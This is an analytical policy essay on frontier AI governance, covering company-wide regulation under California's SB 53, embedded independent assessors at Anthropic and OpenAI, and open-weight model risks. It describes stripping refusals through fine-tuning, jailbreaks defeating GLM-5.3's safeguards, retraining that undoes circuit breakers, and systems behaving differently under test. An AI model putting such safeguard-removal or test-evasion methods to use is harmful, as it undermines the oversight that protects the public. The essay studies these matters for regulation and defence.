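A federal replacement could also govern companies as a whole. Lawfare describes a proposal the executive branch is considering for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. If Congress instead blocked the state laws without replacing them, company-wide safety in the United States would depend mostly on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord.

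### The case for governing organisations

Much of Brundage's case for judging the company as a whole rests on security. A company's model weights are easier to steal if it patches its software slowly or lets staff open work accounts on their personal phones, and testing its chatbot won't reveal either practice. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that a foreign rival could use stolen algorithmic secrets to train a powerful model without the original weights.

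Staff also use context from outside the system. When they notice a network of fraudsters, they may research its email addresses or ask a government whether to close the accounts or keep watching them. A test of the model can't measure how well the team does this.

Brundage also argues that policies change more slowly than products, so testers with limited time can study them properly. When he wrote, he believed no leading company had publicly updated its safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more than four systems and altered many of them repeatedly. The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Policies still change less often than filters, but an assessor can no longer expect a policy to stay fixed for a year.

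Internal deployment is a stronger reason to look at the whole company. A developer might never sell its best model but still use it for research and to train the smaller models it sells. Checks that begin just before a product launches would miss this use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses. SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act, whose application to unreleased models is disputed. The California law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

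Finally, the system that a company shows to testers may differ from the one it uses. Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. He thinks that only scrutiny of the organisation can solve it, because the question is whether testers have the right system. That claim is too strong for public products, because a regulator could buy an ordinary account and compare its answers with those of the system shown to testers. Researchers helped to expose Volkswagen in a similar way, by measuring its cars on the road. A regulator can't do this for a model that stays inside the company, so it needs records, interviews and employees who are free to speak.

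### What should bring a company under the rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking and medicine. Regulators can approve each drug because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks themselves, though, because a bank's failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A hosted AI system resembles the bank's product, since its safety depends on filters and monitoring that the company can change at any time.

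They would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. This spending threshold would catch well-funded laboratories that escape SB 53's upper tier because they have no revenue. It would also avoid questions that SB 53's threshold leaves open about measuring computation, such as how much to count when a company uses one model to write training data for another, or when a training run fails and has to restart.

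A spending threshold would also cover a company that runs hundreds of small models together. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little computation to fall under SB 1047. They also advise caution about rules that apply only after a developer finds a dangerous ability, because such rules would give developers a reason not to look.

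Ball and Ramakrishnan consider SB 53 a sensible intermediate step between regulating models and regulating companies. Training a large enough model brings a company under the Act, but many of the resulting duties apply to the company's wider conduct. The public reports it requires still depend on deciding when a model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report major new capabilities at regular intervals, and report any especially risky decision between those dates, regardless of what the product is called.

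### Where company-wide duties fall short

A well-run company can still sell a dangerous product, and a company-wide rule may define danger too narrowly to cover it. The Grok images harmed a huge number of people but did not fit any of SB 53's three kinds of catastrophe. The Act also covers only models designed for general use, so it could exclude a narrow model trained on biological data. President Biden's 2023 order had set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on such data.

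Small developers are a harder problem. California's legislature acknowledged in the Act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may become catastrophically dangerous and need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They think strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They are less worried that companies will evade a threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, since courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in other industries. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue.

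The Act may also reward companies more for wording their commitments cautiously than for acting carefully, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise of a precise level of protection. Anthropic cited competition when it turned some of its commitments into goals in February, but SB 53 now gives every large developer a legal reason to do the same. The remedy is to specify some minimum commitments, such as how quickly a company must repair a serious jailbreak, and to have outsiders check whether the company meets them.

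### Outside assessors inside the companies

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how involved those evaluators were with each new model. A company could comply by truthfully reporting very little involvement. In late 2026, as a White House deadline for hiring outside auditors approached, Anthropic and OpenAI let some assessors work inside their companies.

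Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, points out that the company can't veto what they publish.

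An early report showed how much redaction can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, according to METR, often had several plausible readings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report still prompted concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

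On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would be able to tell (as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains).
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring.
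- Transluce is spending six weeks on a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Critics think these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards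 for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The terms for publication are better than the terms for access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning, and Apollo found no other proof, OpenAI could keep the statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

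Independence is another concern. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it. The four assessments also focus on alignment and monitoring, so they will probably reveal little about whether someone could steal the weights.

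California could make such arrangements more useful with a small amendment to SB 53. The law's whistleblower rules don't list outside assessors among the people to whom an employee may safely disclose a danger. Adding approved assessors to that list would give an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic firmer legal protection to speak frankly with them.

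## Open-weight models: release without filters or access controls

The assessors who joined Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 can examine the monitoring around a hosted model. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them decides whether to monitor its use. The developer can't see what people ask, limit how much they ask, or withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected.

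### What a download leaves behind

As with stolen weights, trained refusals are the only safeguard left once a model is downloaded. Users can remove them with further training, but often don't need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again.

A model can also fail to refuse dangerous work that doesn't sound malicious. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step.

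Some controls remain because large models need expensive hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can add its own filters, account checks and logs. But users who dislike one host's rules can move to another. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a safety review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service.

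People who run the model themselves on rented servers avoid the hosting company's filters, though the cloud provider can still verify who they are. Someone who owns the hardware avoids both the filters and the identity check. An attacker building a biological weapon also needs physical materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers whatever model the attacker uses. Hacking requires no comparable purchase, so defenders have to rely on fixing their software.

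### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before releasing them the company asked whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the "High" risk level in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

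Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests, but that rate is a poor guide to how an altered copy will behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) altered a model themselves, as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, which did not harm its general abilities. They then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

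The altered model did worse overall than o3, OpenAI's closed model, which the company had placed below the High level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. The margin was wider in hacking than in biology. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

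OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They hadn't given the rival models the hostile training they gave gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do, which makes their case for release somewhat stronger.

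Testing the worst version an attacker could plausibly make was better than counting refusals. Comparing a new model with existing ones is less reassuring as a general rule. If each new open model scores four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each increase looks minor, but ten releases add 40 points. OpenAI's first question guards against this because it uses a fixed threshold, which doesn't rise when rivals release models. A developer that asks only the second question, how the model compares with existing ones, has no limit on the total increase.

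The estimate also dates from August 2025, and people have since built better tools and scaffolds. OpenAI could respond to a new technique by adding a filter to a hosted model, but it can't add one to copies of gpt-oss on other people's machines.

### Removing knowledge before training

A safeguard for an open model has to be in the weights and survive attempts to remove it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference. o4-mini, which did not have the same reduction, performed about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once the researchers removed its refusals.

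O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing far more training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strict filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed about 8% of the main training data. For the final stage of training, they used a milder version, with a classifier to restore harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

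The questions used to measure the effect of filtering covered biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they weren't given a list of possible answers. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as a model trained on all the data.

The filtered models were also unusually hard to retrain. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training by O'Brien and colleagues on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but the same retraining had no such effect on the filtered models.

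But users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is a fair point about experts, but a novice might still need the model to explain the document.

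Ten thousand steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so computing costs would deter almost nobody. Good data may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset used in these attacks and its related tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering could therefore stop a lone amateur but only slow down a state.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on frontier models. The models it was tested on were small, had no training as chatbots and weren't competitive even with open models of their own size. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful programming assistant, whereas removing everything that helps a model understand software flaws would ruin it for programmers.

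### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Hacking ability became the main worry about open models in 2026. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after what it described as two extra weeks of safety assessment.

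Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The research was published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but there is also outside evidence. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the independent research group Epoch AI, includes an October report on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at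 a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Z.ai's two-week delay set a useful precedent but was too short to help them much. Maintainers took two weeks on average just to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then had to install the patch.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models, now mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers take the best open model available and look for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better:

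lag = today's date − most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than today's best open model

They then average the daily results. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculate the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score instead lengthens the average lag from four months to six.

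AISI compared models directly on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. On the short tasks, it matched models released four months before it.

A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

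| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
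| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

CAISI's lags are the gaps between the release dates of GLM-5.2 and the American models it judged similar. The last two rows suggest that public benchmarks make open models look more capable than they are, perhaps because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate may be too low. Another is that closed developers do not release some of their best models.

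It isn't clear whether open models are catching up. AISI's newer estimate of their lag in hacking is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four. About half a year is a reasonable working figure for hacking. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so the lag in dangerous biology could be quite different.

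Users can also narrow the gap by using more computation. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Open models are often cheap enough to make this practical. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

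### What a lead of some months buys

If an open model will match a closed one in six months, even a perfect filter on the closed system can keep its abilities from attackers for only about six months. Defenders who need longer will be exposed for the difference:

months of exposure = months defenders need − months of lag

Defenders can prepare in time if the lag is longer than the time they need. If they need ten months and the lag is six, attackers have four months to use the new ability against unprepared targets.

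Mythos Preview is a rough real-world example. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, while CAISI had measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The two organisations ran the test separately, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an open model had nearly caught up in writing exploits. Defenders had used the time to find many flaws, but most of those that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in early November.

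Biological defences take longer to prepare, so half a year would probably help defenders less, and they would need to start well before a dangerous model appeared.

Filters are still worth having because closed developers keep releasing better models, and a filter on the newest one withholds capabilities that open models don't yet have. Once open models catch up with an older closed system, its developer should consider relaxing the filter on it. Governments could plan defences using the same estimates of how long open models take to catch up, counting from the release of a more capable closed model.

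### Why people want open models anyway

Some research is impossible without the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had to alter models repeatedly to learn which safeguards survive, and they published their own models so that others could continue the work. AISI also depends on open weights for some of its safety research.

Control over data is a large attraction for businesses. A law firm can run a downloaded model on its own servers and never send a client's documents to an AI company, which avoids the dispute over Fable 5's 30-day storage rule. No supplier can change or discontinue the downloaded model, and a government can't easily switch it off. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline in June, a Canadian company running an open model on its own machines could have kept working.

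Open models also put pressure on prices. Airbnb uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its customer service agent, according to a Reuters story in ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which have few security staff and old equipment. Delangue's argument works better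 for technology companies that can use a new model immediately.

Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous abilities. A customer service agent doesn't need to write exploits, and a law firm can sort documents with last year's model. Waiting several months before publishing a model with a major new hacking ability would therefore be only a small inconvenience to most users. Because a developer can publish later but can't take back weights that people have already copied, it has a good reason to delay when the tests are inconclusive.

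Delaying release also has drawbacks. It leaves the strongest models with a few companies for longer, and defenders who aren't on those companies' access lists have to wait. Delay also achieves much less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, so a developer that holds back relies partly on companies in other countries to hold back too.

### How the rules treat open weights

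The EU AI Act's exemptions for free and open-source models don't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. But very capable open models can fall below the Act's computation threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10^24 operations for gpt-oss-120b and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The second figure is only 3% below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's.

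When the European Commission considers which models below the threshold to designate, it should look closely at open ones, because it has little power over them after they are released. It could order companies in Europe to stop offering a model, but a recall wouldn't reach copies on private computers.

The American review before release has a larger gap. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the voluntary framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that officials might review open models later if their abilities improved sharply. The exemption spares American developers a burden while they compete with cheap Chinese models, and it may do little harm as long as American open models stay well behind. But it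 leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse, so a review after publication would come too late.

Chinese models are outside the framework too. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings, and that the Commerce Department had looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would require a licence for dealings with them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the department had not done so as of mid-October. By November, officials were also discussing a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

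Disclosure could make companies like Airbnb less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but it wouldn't prevent misuse, since criminals won't disclose which model they use. A ban would have much the same weakness, because it would mostly bind companies that obey the law. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because anyone can copy them.

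With American developers, it is easiest to act before a model is published. The government could end the exemption for open models with advanced hacking ability and ask for the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Developers could also give defenders the model some months before everyone else. These steps wouldn't bind Z.ai, but its decision to briefly hold back GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers may be willing to discuss similar ones.
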